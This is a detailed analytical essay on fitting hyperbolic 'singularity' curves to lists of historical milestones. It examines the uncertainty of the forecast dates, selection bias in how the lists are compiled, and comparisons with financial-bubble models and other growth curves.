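The derivation also explains why β is so close to 1 in both lists. The formula y = C/x holds for every r above 1, so β is 1 whenever the time left shrinks by a steady factor. The good fit and the exponent of 1 are therefore largely the same finding. Tsirel (2020), of the Mining Institute in St Petersburg, makes this explicit in *Big History и Singularity как метафоры, гипотезы и прогноз* (in English, *Big History and Singularity as Metaphors, Hypotheses, and Predictions*). He observes that in both lists most gaps are longer than the next by a similar factor, averaging close to e. Gaps like that form a geometric progression, and he shows that the rates from such a progression always lie on a hyperbola.

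That average fits Panov's list but is too high for Modis's, where the gaps shrink by a factor of only 2.1 on average. Individual factors range from 0.84 to 7.2 in Modis's list and from 0.91 to 7.0 in Panov's. A factor below 1 means that a gap is followed by a longer one. A log-log plot that covers billions of years makes such differences look small.

The factor r depends on how finely the compiler divides history. Keeping only every second milestone on a perfectly regular list squares r, and adding a milestone in the right place within every gap reduces r to its square root. Tsirel draws the curves for factors of √e, e and e². On a log-log plot they are parallel lines that differ only in height. Listing 20 milestones instead of 40 therefore changes C but not β or t*, provided that the list is thinned evenly. The constant for Modis's list is larger mostly because he has more milestones.

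### Where in the gap to place the rate

C also depends on which date we use for each rate. A rate calculated from a gap applies to the whole gap, but plotting it as a point requires a single date. Korotayev uses the start of the gap. If 100 years are left and r is 2, the next milestone comes after 50 years, so the rate is 0.02 a year. Multiplying that rate by the years left gives a C of 2 at the start of the gap, 1.5 at the midpoint (75 years left), and 1 at the end (50 years left).

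The formulas for any r are:

start of the gap: C = r/(r - 1)

midpoint: C = (r + 1)/(2(r - 1))

end of the gap: C = 1/(r - 1)

| Factor r | C at the start | C at the midpoint | C at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| 2.67 | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.60 |

Tsirel uses the midpoint. In a note, Korotayev reports calculations by Alexey Fomin showing that the midpoint brings the constant for Panov's list closer to 1 than to 2, and the table shows the same. Korotayev also says that the curve for Kurzweil's milestones differs from Kurzweil's own example of a singularity, y = 1/x, only in having 2 rather than 1 in the numerator. That 2 comes partly from Modis's number of milestones and partly from placing each rate at the start of its gap, so a different list or placement could change it. The choice of point has no effect on t* if the milestones follow the rule exactly,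 but with real, irregular gaps it could move the date somewhat.

### How the number of milestones grows

The hyperbola describes how fast milestones arrive. The total number of milestones follows a different curve, which comes from adding up the rate over time. If n is the number of milestones so far and milestones arrive smoothly instead of one by one, then

dn/dt = C/(t* - t)

and integrating gives

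n = A - C·ln(t* - t)

where A is a constant that depends on where the count begins. From one milestone to the next, n must rise by exactly 1 while the time left shrinks by a factor of r. The formula gives a rise of C·ln r, so C must be 1/ln r. This is the constant for a smooth curve, and it is a little below the midpoint value: 1.44 when r is 2 and 1.02 when r is 2.67. Korotayev derives the same expression in an appendix. He treats the number of milestones as an index of the planet's complexity, on the assumption that each milestone adds one level.

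The rate grows in proportion to 1/(t* - t), but the count grows only as a logarithm. Each time the years left fall to a tenth, the rate goes up tenfold, while the count rises by just 3.3 if r is 2, or by 2.3 if r is 2.67. With 2029 as the singularity date, the years left fall from ten billion at the first milestone on Modis's list to 34 at the last, in only 26 steps.

The count reaches infinity at t*, but it stays small until very late. If r is 2, the milestones after the Internet come in 2012, 2020 and 2024, and two more follow by about the start of the last year before t*. Between 1995 and one second before t*, the formula gives about 30 new milestones, slightly more than Modis lists for the previous ten billion years. Infinitely many more would have to occur in the last second.

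## Measuring how uncertain the singularity date is

Korotayev supports his singularity date of 2029 for the Modis list with an R² of 0.9989, but he gives no margin of error. The R² provides almost no information about how precise the date is.

Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, complains about the same habit in Kurzweil, who prints an R² on his exponential fits "as a stamp of quality control" and estimates no uncertainties. Modis draws two very different trends, one steep and one practically flat, that have an R² of 1 between them. He prefers the sum of squared residuals or the chi-square per degree of freedom. To calculate the chi-square per degree of freedom, one divides each residual by the error expected for that point, squares the results, adds them up, and divides the sum by the number of points minus the number of fitted constants. A value near 1 means that the curve misses the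 data by about as much as the expected errors.

### Why R² hardly changes with the date

The table shows fits of the hyperbola y = C/(t* - t) to the 26 gaps in the Modis list for six singularity dates t*, with C chosen to give the best fit for each date. The last column gives the fitted length of the gap from 1950 to 1995, which was actually 45 years.

| Singularity date t* | Best C | Sum of squared residuals | R² | Fitted length of the last gap, in years |
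|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.90 | 1.19 | 0.9986 | 26 |
| 2005 | 1.92 | 1.10 | 0.9987 | 29 |
| 2029 | 1.97 | 0.96 | 0.9989 | 40 |
| 2060 | 2.03 | 1.14 | 0.9987 | 54 |
| 2200 | 2.21 | 3.16 | 0.9963 | 113 |
| 3000 | 2.73 | 13.8 | 0.984 | 384 |

R² changes only in the fourth decimal place for singularity dates between 2000 and 2060. Even a fit with the singularity in the year 3000 has an R² of 0.984, although its curve makes the last gap between milestones more than eight times too long.

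R² is this insensitive because the data span such a huge range. The squared differences between the logarithms of the rates and their average add up to 848. With t* at 2029, the squared residuals add up to 0.96, so R² is 1 - 0.96/848. Moving t* to 2060 increases the sum of squared residuals by 0.19, or a fifth, but lowers R² by only about 0.0002. The change of date affects the fit only at the most recent milestones, so the billions of years that make R² so high provide almost no help in choosing between 2029 and 2060.

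### A 95% range for the Modis list

The sum of squared residuals is more useful than R² because one can work out how far it may rise before a date becomes implausible. Suppose that the errors in the logarithms of the gaps are independent, come from the same normal distribution and have nothing to do with the age of the milestone. The calculation then goes like this:

1. The sum of squared residuals has its minimum, 0.956, at a t* of about 2027.
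2. The fit estimates two constants, C and t*, from 26 gaps, which leaves 24 degrees of freedom. Dividing 0.956 by 24 gives an error variance of 0.040, which corresponds to the typical error of about 20% per gap.
3. For 24 degrees of freedom, the 95% range extends about 2.06 standard errors in each direction. The square of 2.06 is about 4.26, and multiplying this by the error variance gives 0.17.
4. The 95% range consists of all dates for which the sum of squared residuals is below 0.956 + 0.17, or about 1.125.

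The sum crosses that limit at about 2003 and again at about 2058, so the Modis list is compatible with any singularity date in that 55-year span. More than 40% of the span had passed by late 2026. The standard error of the date is about 13 years.

The same calculation for Panov's list, with the midpoints that Korotayev uses, gives a best date of about 2019 and a range from 1996 to 2051. With the exponent fixed at 1, the two lists give dates eight years apart, while Korotayev's fits with a free exponent gave dates two years apart. Both differences are small compared with the errors. Even if both lists had the same true date, with independent errors of 13 years each, their estimates would fall within two years of each other only about one time in twelve. The two-year agreement is therefore partly luck, and it doesn't show that either date is accurate to two years.

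### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The calculation above fixed the exponent β at 1. Korotayev didn't fix it when he found his date, and there is no strong reason to assume a value in advance. If β is free, a later date can fit almost as well with a slightly different slope, and the range for the Modis list widens to about 2002–2074.

The calculation also assumed that all gaps have errors of the same size, and it took that size from the 20% scatter across all 26 gaps. But about two thirds of the information about t* comes from the last gap, and most of the rest comes from the one before it. If those two gaps are uncertain by 40%, the range for the date nearly doubles. The compiler's choices could easily produce errors that large, since listing one more event between 1950 and 1995 cuts that gap in two.

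The fit also treats the milestone dates as exact. Changing Modis's last entry from 1995 to 2000, the year of the first draft of the human genome, moves the best-fitting singularity date to about 2032. Changing it to 1969, the year of the first ARPANET message, moves the singularity to about 1989, which has already passed.

The remaining assumption is that the gaps are independent. A compiler who divides some periods more finely than others will produce runs of gaps that are too short or too long, and 26 such gaps contain less information than 26 independent ones. Neighbouring gaps also share a milestone, so an error in its date lengthens one gap and shortens the other. In the Modis list, neighbouring residuals have a correlation of only about -0.16, which could easily be chance in such a short series. Dependence is therefore probably a smaller problem here than violations of the other three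 assumptions. But this check cannot detect an error that affects the whole list, such as a tendency to notice more events in recent times.

### Dropping the last gap

Fitting only the other 25 gaps, without the one from 1950 to 1995, moves the best-fit singularity date from about 2027 to about 2003. The 95% range becomes 1969 to 2051.

The last two gaps suggest different singularity dates. On the fitted curve, which puts the singularity in 2029, the gap that began in 1900 should have lasted 65 years but lasted 50, which suggests an earlier singularity. The next gap should have lasted 40 years but lasted 45, which suggests a later one. Korotayev's date is a compromise between the two.

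Cutting more milestones from the list, or adding one, moves the singularity date again. Each row of the table refits the curve, with the exponent fixed at 1, to a list that ends at a different milestone. The last row uses the old list plus the 2023 AI milestone that Modis introduced in 2025.

| Last milestone on the list | Year | Best singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1775 | 2078 |
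| Modern physics | 1900 | 2030 |
| DNA structure, transistor | 1950 | 2003 |
| Internet | 1995 | 2027 |
| AI | 2023 | 2043 |

The estimated singularity date does not stabilize as more milestones are added. It moves 27 years earlier between the second and third rows, then 40 years later with the next two milestones. Korotayev's curve predicts a milestone in about 2012, and having none until 2023 moves the singularity date 16 years later.

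The early rows also make the method look better than it is. A forecaster in 1775 would not have had Modis's list, because Modis chose and dated the older milestones using what was known in 2000.

### Charlemagne and Napoleon

Bellina and colleagues conclude that estimating a reliable singularity date is "almost impossible" because the statistical error is so high. Their fits give 2058 ± 17.8 years for the Modis list and 2016 ± 2.9 years for Panov's list. They point out that the 2016 date had already passed, and that the result depends strongly on where the data end.

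For the Modis list, their formula divides the last gap, 45 years, by a fitted slope of 0.513 to get 87.7 years, then adds this to the date when the last gap began. Ten more years in the last gap would therefore move the predicted singularity almost 20 years later.

Part of the difference between their two dates comes from counting Modis's dates back from 2020 instead of 2000, not from statistical uncertainty. Their 2058 therefore corresponds to 2038, which reduces the difference from 42 years to 22. Their dates for Panov's recent milestones need no such correction. The error of ±17.8 years for Modis's list is hard to trace, since their slope error of ±0.007 accounts for only about one year of it. The rest presumably comes from the 45-year gap. For Panov's list, ±2.9 years looks much too small next to the range of 1996 to 2051 calculated above.

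Bellina and colleagues retell an example about world population to show how the predicted singularity date moves with the last observation. In their version, Charlemagne, with data up to the year 800, would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon would have predicted one just 30 years ahead. They trace the example to *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, a 1960 paper by von Foerster and two colleagues.

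These numbers cannot be right if they are read as the years left until the singularity. On a hyperbola, the yearly growth rate is 1 divided by the years left. A singularity 30 years after Napoleon would have required the world's population to grow by 3.3% a year in his time, which is faster than it has ever grown, even when growth peaked in the 1960s. For Charlemagne, the required rate is 0.33% a year, about four times the rate on von Foerster's own curve. The numbers make much more sense as errors in the forecast date. Charlemagne's forecast would have been accurate to within 300 years, and Napoleon's to within 30.

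On this reading, the example shows how slowly the forecast of the date improves. On von Foerster's curve, Charlemagne had about 1,230 years left and Napoleon a little over 200. An error of 300 years for Charlemagne is about a quarter of the time left, and an error of 30 years for Napoleon is about a seventh. The forecast improves mainly because the forecaster is closer to the event. The last milestone on the Modis list is in 1995, and the standard error of 13 years is about 40% of the 32 years from then until 2027.

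### Critical times in financial bubbles

The people with the most practice in estimating such dates study stock markets. Some physicists and economists treat a bubble as growth that feeds on itself, because rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further. They fit a curve with a singularity to the price and read off a critical time, at which the bubble should end in a crash or some other change of regime. Their standard model is the log-periodic power law:

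ln p = A + (t* - t)^m · [B + D·cos(ω·ln(t* - t) - φ)]

Here p is the expected price and t* is the critical time. Because m lies between 0 and 1, the price stays finite at t*, but its growth rate goes to infinity. The cosine adds oscillations that get faster as t* approaches. D sets their size, ω their frequency and φ their starting point. The model has seven constants to estimate, compared with two or three in the milestone fits, but it is fitted to hundreds of daily prices.

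Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, recommend treating the critical time separately from the other constants. For each possible t*, they find the best-fitting values of the other constants and record the remaining error. They plot this error against t*, for example for the Shanghai stock index before its fall in late 2007. The broader the valley in the plot, the more dates fit about equally well, and the less precisely the data determine t*. The table of sums of squares for the Modis list is a small version of this plot. Filimonov and Sornette also warn against trusting an answer just because a fitting procedure returned it, since every procedure returns some answer.

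A plot like this can still make the date look too certain, because it treats the best values of the other constants as exact. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016) correct for this in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast of the Burst of Financial Bubbles* by replacing the single best date with a range that includes the uncertainty in the other constants. Sornette, who helped create the model, and his co-authors call earlier estimates of the critical time "quite unstable". In the milestone fit, letting the exponent vary similarly widened the range by about 17 years.

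Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, explain why the date is so unstable. They call a combination of constants "stiff" if a small change in it greatly increases the sum of squared residuals, and "sloppy" if a large change hardly affects it. For the 834 days before the Hong Kong crash of 1987, they calculated how sharply the sum curves upwards as each combination changes. The curvature for the stiffest combination was more than a billion times that for the sloppiest, and the critical time was one of the sloppiest constants. Adding or removing a single data point could therefore change the diagnosis of a bubble.

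The milestone fit has the same weakness, but less severely. With t* at 2029, changing the exponent from 1.00 to 1.02 and refitting C raises the sum of squared residuals from 0.96 to 1.17. Moving t* by 31 years, to 2060, raises it only to 1.14. The Modis list therefore determines the exponent to within one or two per cent but leaves the date uncertain by decades.

Brée and colleagues also tested the method on artificial prices with a known critical time. They generated 1,000 series from the model itself and added noise similar to that of the 1987 bubble. The average of the 1,000 estimates settled on the right date about 60 trading days before the crash. But an investor has only one series. Even in this favourable case, where the data followed the model, the standard deviation of a single estimate was about half of the time left. With 60 days left, the standard deviation is 30 days, so the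 95% range runs from the present day to about 120 days ahead.

Some analysts estimate the uncertainty by refitting the curve with different start and end points for the data and collecting the resulting dates. Brée and colleagues object that a sloppy constant will always change a lot when the data change, but nothing guarantees that the size of the changes equals the real uncertainty. Likewise, the table of refits with different last milestones shows that the date is unstable, but its spread from 2003 to 2078 is not a confidence interval.

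In *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, Brée and Joseph (2010) fitted the model to real prices from the bubbles before 11 crashes in Hong Kong between 1970 and 2008, using data up to the peak of each bubble. For the November 1980 peak, their best fit put the crash 52 days after the peak, while another fit, with an error less than 6% larger, put it 3 days after. For the March 2000 peak, the best fit gave 290 days and a fit with an error about 5% larger gave 9 days. Prices began to fall immediately after both peaks, so the slightly worse fit gave the better forecast each time.

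They also find that earlier studies rarely tested the goodness of fit and usually didn't report how sensitive the constants were. For four of the eight Hong Kong bubbles in those studies, the researchers had chosen a starting date later than the market's lowest point, in one case by more than three years. Compilers of milestone lists can similarly choose whether to begin with the Big Bang, the Milky Way or the origin of life.

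The end of the data matters even more. In *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, Feigenbaum tested daily price changes in the S&P 500 index before the crash of October 1987. When he left out the last year and used only 1980 to 1986, which covers most of the supposed bubble, the oscillating part of the model was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

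Bubbles may still have critical times. The model's best fit for the Hong Kong peak of October 2007 put the crash on the right day, and Brée and Joseph think it is worth finding out whether the method can give probabilities of a crash. But milestone fits have far fewer data points near the supposed singularity than market fits, and they can't be tested on earlier singularities the way market fits can be tested on earlier crashes.

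### What a fit should report

Anyone who publishes a singularity date should report at least the following:

- a range for the date, with the exponent free and the method of calculation stated
- the sum of squared residuals for a wide span of dates, so that readers can see how broad the valley is
- the typical error of the curve in plain terms, such as "20% per gap", next to any R²
- the date that results from dropping each of the last two or three gaps
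- the effect of other defensible dates for the recent milestones, such as 1969 for the Internet
- a test on artificial lists with a known singularity date and realistic errors, showing how often the stated range contains the true date

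## Testing whether the list itself creates the pattern

A singularity date is meaningful only if the gaps between major events really shrank. The gaps could also appear to shrink because of how people make lists, since most people know more about the last century than about any century of the Stone Age. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2001) suspected that such trends come from connecting arbitrarily chosen milestones. In 2006, a blogger showed that one simple habit of list-makers is enough to produce the whole hyperbola.

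### An evenly filled timeline

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) assumes that list-makers want to cover a very long period and to include some recent events so that the list means something to their readers. They can do both on a logarithmic timeline but not on an ordinary one.

Suppose the list-maker spreads events evenly along such a timeline. Let a be the age of one milestone and b the age of the next, both counted back from the year in which the list-maker is working. Even spacing means that the logarithms of the two ages always differ by the same amount s:

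ln a - ln b = s

The ratio a/b is therefore a fixed factor, r = e^s, and the gap between the milestones is

a - b = a·(1 - 1/r)

Each gap is proportional to the age of the milestone that begins it, so the milestone rate follows a hyperbola, y = C/a, where a is the milestone's age. Panov's steady factor also gives a hyperbola, but with the years left until t* in place of a. The hyperbola here goes to infinity in the year someone compiles the list, and its derivation uses no facts about evolution or technology.

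Events on a list can follow the same hyperbola even if list-makers don't space them logarithmically. This happens if great events occur at a constant rate and the chance that people still consider an event great is inversely proportional to its age. The post gives the example of someone in 1600, who would have listed as many world-changing events for the previous century as we would for the twentieth. A list-maker today combines those earlier events into one entry, "the Reformation".

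The post's own check on Modis's data is weak. It plots the gaps between events against the events' ages on linear axes and gets an R² of 0.7 for a straight line, but on linear axes the few oldest events outweigh all the others in the fit.

*Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), published on the same blog earlier that month, proposed that milestones come faster because there are more people to produce them. The rate in the title is roughly double what the 27 dates give. The 50-year gap that began in 1900, when about 1.6 billion people were alive, gives 1.25 milestones per century per billion people, and the 45-year gap that began in 1950, when there were 2.5 billion, gives 0.9. If population growth is the cause, the acceleration is real, but population growth can't explain the part of the list that predates humans. The blogger left open how much of the recent acceleration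 comes from population and how much from selection.

### Drum, Kelly and Kurzweil

In September 2005, Kevin Drum complained in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* that Kurzweil's chart "cheats" by stopping about 30 years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart.

Drum's reading of the line is fair. On a hyperbola with a constant of 2, the gap after a milestone is half its age, so a two-week-old milestone should have a successor after one week. But this would be true in any year, because the chart counts time back from the present. If the years are counted towards 2029 instead, the fitted gap in September 2005 is about 12 years. Drum's point about weekly inventions is therefore a good argument against a singularity in 2005, but not against one in 2029.

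Kurzweil replied in an email that Washington Monthly printed. He wrote that nobody may extend a log-log plot, that a logarithmic time axis cannot go into the future, and that he only wanted to show past acceleration. He is right about the axis, because the present is infinitely far away on it. But Drum extended the line only through years that had already passed, so if the line fails there, it fails as a description of the recent past. Extending a log-log line is also valid in itself. Korotayev does it by counting the years left until t* instead of the years before the present.

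In early 2006, the writer Kevin Kelly used Drum's version of the chart to argue that a singularity would seem near whenever the graph was drawn. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, he wrote that Benjamin Franklin would have found one in 1800 if he had drawn the graph then, and that someone in 3006 will find one too. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument doesn't depend on him.) Kelly's reason is that exponential growth looks the same at every point, so on ordinary axes the curve always seems to shoot up just before the right-hand edge of the graph. If the graph is redrawn ten years later, the part that looked steep is flat and the curve shoots up at the new edge.

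Kelly is right about exponentials, but the singularity of a true hyperbola stays at t*. If milestones followed a hyperbola with a constant of 2 and a singularity in 2029, they would have occurred at a rate of one per 115 years around 1800. A singularity in 1800 would have required several milestones in the few decades before it, and Franklin would not have found them. His graph would have followed a straight line for most of the past and then levelled off.

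Franklin would have seen a singularity in 1800 only if he had chosen milestones for his own list that were evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline. Kelly's conclusion therefore follows from how the list-maker chooses milestones and doesn't require exponential growth.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He repeated that the graphs only show past acceleration, and added that by "singularity" he means something like the event horizon of a black hole, not a point of infinity. He wrote that anyone who wants to extend the trend should plot the logarithm of the gap against ordinary time. A straight line on that graph is an exponential, which is a different curve from the one in his chart. Kurzweil thus gives up any date calculated from the chart and keeps only the claim that there was acceleration. That claim is still open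 to the selection argument, because an evenly filled logarithmic timeline shows acceleration whether or not there was any.

### Schmidhuber's halving intervals

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has both argued for and doubted a convergence of history, sometimes in the same paper. He began with the history of computing, in which the first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, the idea of a program-controlled computer from the 1830s, the theory of computation and the first working computers from 1931 to 1941, and the World Wide Web from 1990. The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years. Because each is about half the one before, he predicted that the next upheaval would come by 2015 and that the series would end around 2040. In *The New AI*, he called this prediction a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking".

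In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber extended the pattern over 40,000 years. He counted back from 2040, the end point he calls Omega, in lifetimes of 80 years, doubling the number of lifetimes at each step.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Year | What he places there |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BCE | Bow and arrow |
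| 128 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | First high civilizations, writing |
| 32 | 520 BCE | Greek democracy and science, Asian religions |
| 16 | 760 CE | Printing in China, spread of Islamic culture |
| 8 | 1400 | Vast Asian empire, guns, Western printing, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, modern medicine |
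| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, DNA structure |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |
| 1/4 | 2020 | Still in the future when he wrote |

These dates lie on a hyperbola by construction, with each step halving the time left. Schmidhuber claims that the events match them with an error of "not much more than 10 percent". This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because about 29% of events scattered at random over the logarithmic timeline would fall within 10% of one of the dates. Many of his dates also have several events to choose from. Even so, the Reformation misses by 18%, since it began 523 years before 2040 and is matched to the date 640 years before 2040.

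Schmidhuber asks readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963 and doesn't expect to live long past 2040, so he has a motive for finding patterns that end in his lifetime. He also notes that the historians behind Kurzweil's lists are all contemporaries and may share a bias. He then imagines a historian in 1525 looking back on three breakthroughs: printing in the West around 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the dates would converge on 1540.

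He then asks whether such lists just reflect how people store memories. Individuals and societies may give the same amount of memory to each doubling of age, so that the period from two to four lifetimes ago gets as much as the period from four to eight. This is the evenly filled logarithmic timeline again, which produces a hyperbola that ends in the present. He also mentions a second rule, in which all events older than n years get an amount of memory proportional to 1/n. If this amount is the total for those events, the number remembered per year would fall as 1/n² and the exponent would be 2. Both milestone lists have exponents close to 1, so they fit the first rule much better. Schmidhuber (2012) describes the same convergence and raises the same doubt.

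Modis has had the same doubt about his own list. In a 2012 book chapter, quoted in his 2025 paper, he recalls someone telling him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and should be on the list. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either, and conceded that fading memory alone could explain the pattern.

Modis now gives two reasons for thinking that forgetting isn't the whole explanation. The first is that a handful of events of the very highest importance should keep that importance over time. This reason is weak because we can judge the importance of ancient events only from today. The second is that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten something so important. This supports his forecasts more than it supports the long hyperbola, and even in recent centuries a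 list-maker can merge events without forgetting any. For example, one of his 2025 milestones, dated to 104 years before 2000, is a cluster of 19 events that includes the First World War.

### A placebo test

A list of dates scattered at random over a logarithmic timeline can serve as a control for milestone lists, just as the placebo group in a drug trial shows how much patients improve without the drug.

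Such a list is easy to make from the decimals of π. The first 108 form 27 four-digit numbers, starting with 1415, 9265 and 3589. Dividing each number by 10,000 gives its position on a logarithmic timeline from 5 years ago to 10 billion years ago, the same range as the Modis list. One can then sort the dates, calculate the 26 gaps between them, and fit y = C/(t* - t) with t* fixed at the present.

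The R² of this meaningless list is 0.975.

The result isn't specific to π. On a random list, the logarithm of the age falls by a random step from each date to the next, and the residual depends only on the size of that step. The variance of the residuals is 1 if the average step is 1, and 1.07 if the average step is 0.82, as it is on the Modis list. The total variance of the logarithms of the Modis rates is about 34, so random dates over the same range should have an R² of about 1 - 1.07/34, or 0.97.

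| List | Variance of the residuals | Typical error in a gap | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates, expected | 1.07 | factor of 2.8 | 0.97 |
| Random dates from π | 1.06 | factor of 2.8 | 0.975 |
| Modis list | 0.04 | about 20% | 0.999 |
| Panov list | 0.04 | about 20% | 0.999 |

An R² of 0.97 can therefore arise without any law of history. But Modis's and Panov's lists are much more regular than the random ones, with a residual variance more than 25 times smaller. Random dates often fall close together, and the closest pair on the π list differs in age by only 3%. The closest pair on the Modis list, the first mammals and the first flowering plants, differs by a factor of 1.5. If the steps between dates were random with the same average size, only about two in a million lists of this length would have no closer pair, so something other than chance spaced these milestones.

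The pattern could come from a law of history or from the way the list was compiled. Someone who wants one event per era will skip a second event that comes soon after the first, or merge the two. *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), a blog post on Kurzweil's chart, points out that the chart treats the telephone, electricity and radio as a single event, although each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer. Listing them separately, about 15 years apart, would disrupt the chart's line.

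Modis's sorting method could also explain the regularity of his list. Cutting the logarithmic timeline into equal intervals and putting one random date in each reduces the residual variance from 1.07 to about 0.16. If each milestone is instead the average of 11 random dates in its interval, about the number Modis had per cluster, the variance falls to less than 0.01. The variance of the real list, 0.04, lies between these figures. Modis's intervals may not have been equal, as the calculation assumes, but it shows that sorting and averaging random dates can produce a list at least as regular as his.

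Panov's list is just as regular, and Panov didn't sort anybody's dates into intervals, so sorting can't be the general explanation. Either Panov's judgement produced the regular spacing, or the revolutions really happened at those intervals. We can't tell which from the size of the residuals.

### Comparing lists from different years

If selection creates the pattern, the singularity date t* is the year the list was compiled, so it moves forward with every new list. If a real law creates it, t* is the same no matter who compiles the list or when. The table compares the two cases for a gap that begins 100 years before the list is compiled, using a constant of 2 for both and t* = 2029 for the law.

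| List compiled in | Length of the gap under selection | Length of the gap under a law ending in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 50 years | 165 years |
| 1900 | 50 years | 115 years |
| 2000 | 50 years | 65 years |

For a list from 2000, selection and the law give similar predictions. On the Modis list, the gap that began in 1900 lasted exactly 50 years, as selection predicts. But the next gap lasted 45 years, while selection predicts 25 and the law predicts 40.

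The fitted dates don't settle the question either. The 95% range for Panov's list includes 2004 and 2005, when he published it. The range for Modis's list starts in 2003, a year after he published his milestones. The Modis result slightly favours a law, but it depends entirely on the gap after 1950.

Both views predict the agreement between the two independent lists, which is Korotayev's main argument for a real law. If selection creates the pattern, people who choose events in the same way and publish within three years of each other should also get nearly the same date.

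Waiting for new milestones is a better test than shortening a modern list, because a list that someone spaced evenly from the year 2000 still points to 2000 after losing its last few entries. Modis calculated that continued exponential growth in complexity would have brought milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he found none of them. He has since added only AI, which moves the best singularity date from 2027 to 2043. The date should move later like this if selection creates the pattern and stay the same if the milestones follow a law, but a 16-year shift is not much more than one standard error.

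### Rule-based lists and older lists

A list-maker with a fixed rule would have less freedom to space events evenly. Aunger (2007), in *A rigorous periodization of ‘big’ history*, proposes a rule from physics. He treats history since the Big Bang as a series of systems that manage ever larger flows of energy, and looks for the steps at which the work done by a system jumps to a new level. The same rule could be applied to the Stone Age and the twentieth century. If the resulting dates still lay on a hyperbola, the list-maker's sense of importance couldn't be the reason, but loss of evidence could, since archaeologists can miss a small step in energy use 300,000 years ago that nobody would miss in 1900.

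No single rule is generally accepted. *Review and Analysis of Big History Periodization Approaches* recommends that a working group develop a common scheme, and Aunger (2024), in *On Trends and Periods in Big History*, reports that the field still struggles to reach a consensus.

Evolutionary trees provide lists of events outside human history. *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (2008) reports that the major evolutionary steps of primates, rodents, North American horses and two groups of dinosaurs come faster towards a critical date, in a geometric progression like Panov's. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) discusses the objection that we see all fossils from the present, and that more events may be missing the further back we look. It concludes that this "perspective" bias cannot account for the pattern.

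The exceptions support that conclusion. Evolution slows down in echinoderms, the group that includes starfish and sea urchins, and some lineages show steps at regular intervals. Neither should happen if viewing fossils from the present always created acceleration. But someone still has to decide which changes count as major. Acceleration within separate lineages, each with its own critical date, also doesn't support a single singularity date for all of history.

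The human embryo's development slows down, and the fitted curve starts close to conception, so the method can recover a date that we know independently. But embryologists may also divide the first days after conception more finely than the later months, which would produce the same curve even if development followed no such law.

The most decisive evidence would come from lists that people wrote long ago. *A Cute Gimmick* imitates one from 1906:

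- printing press, 450 years earlier
- steam engine, 200
- railroad, 100
- telegraph, 70
- telephone, 30
- radio, 12

The post jokes that humans were going to transcend biology around 1945. Fitting a hyperbola to the five gaps gives an earlier date, about 1913, which is close to the year the list was supposedly compiled, as expected if the choice of milestones creates the pattern. But with only five gaps, the 95% range still includes 2029, and the list is a modern invention written to make this point.

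In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams made a similar calculation. He divided history into phases and assumed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous one. His "mechanical" phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The next would last about 17 years and the one after that about four, which would bring human thought to its limit in 1921. He added that if the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the limit would come in about 2025. His first date was only 12 years after he made the calculation, but this is weak evidence because he assumed his law instead of fitting it to a list of events.

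A proper test would take a chronology from around 1800 whose author picked the greatest events of all time, and fit a hyperbola to it. The author wouldn't have known the age of the Earth or about dinosaurs, but recorded history alone would provide enough gaps between events. A hyperbola ending in 2029 has gaps of 115 to 120 years in the 1790s. If the author's gaps had already shrunk to a decade or two by then, the list would contradict a fixed singularity date in 2029.

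## Comparing the blow-up with other growth curves

Korotayev's hyperbola fits the Modis list closely (R² = 0.9989), but other curves might fit it too. Modis himself fitted different curves to the same dates and concluded that change is about to slow down.

### What makes a comparison fair

Competing curves should face the same data and the same measure of error, which here is the sum of squared residuals in natural logarithms. They also need a penalty for extra constants, because a curve with more constants has more freedom to bend towards the data. A common penalty is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

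AIC = N·ln(S/N) + 2k

N is the number of gaps, S is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of constants. A lower score is better, so adding a constant improves the score only if it lowers N·ln(S/N) by more than 2.

The penalty matters for a second analysis in Modis's 2002 article. He drew seven small S-curves through his milestones, one for each phase of history from "Cosmic" to "Scientific". Seven logistic curves have 21 constants, and he had 27 data points. He admits he drew the curves to guide the eye, because each phase had too few milestones for a proper fit.

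The hardest test is to forecast gaps left out of the fit, since matching a known past is much easier than predicting what comes next.

### The hyperbola and the exponential

Korotayev drew the best hyperbola and the best exponential through the Modis list. The milestones follow the hyperbola and curve away from the exponential.

In a recalculation, the best-fitting exponential in calendar time has a sum of squared residuals of about 615, compared with 0.96 for the hyperbola. Its R² is only 0.28, and its predicted gaps are typically off by a factor of about 160. For 1950, it predicts a gap of 134,000 years between milestones, while the gap in the list is 45 years.

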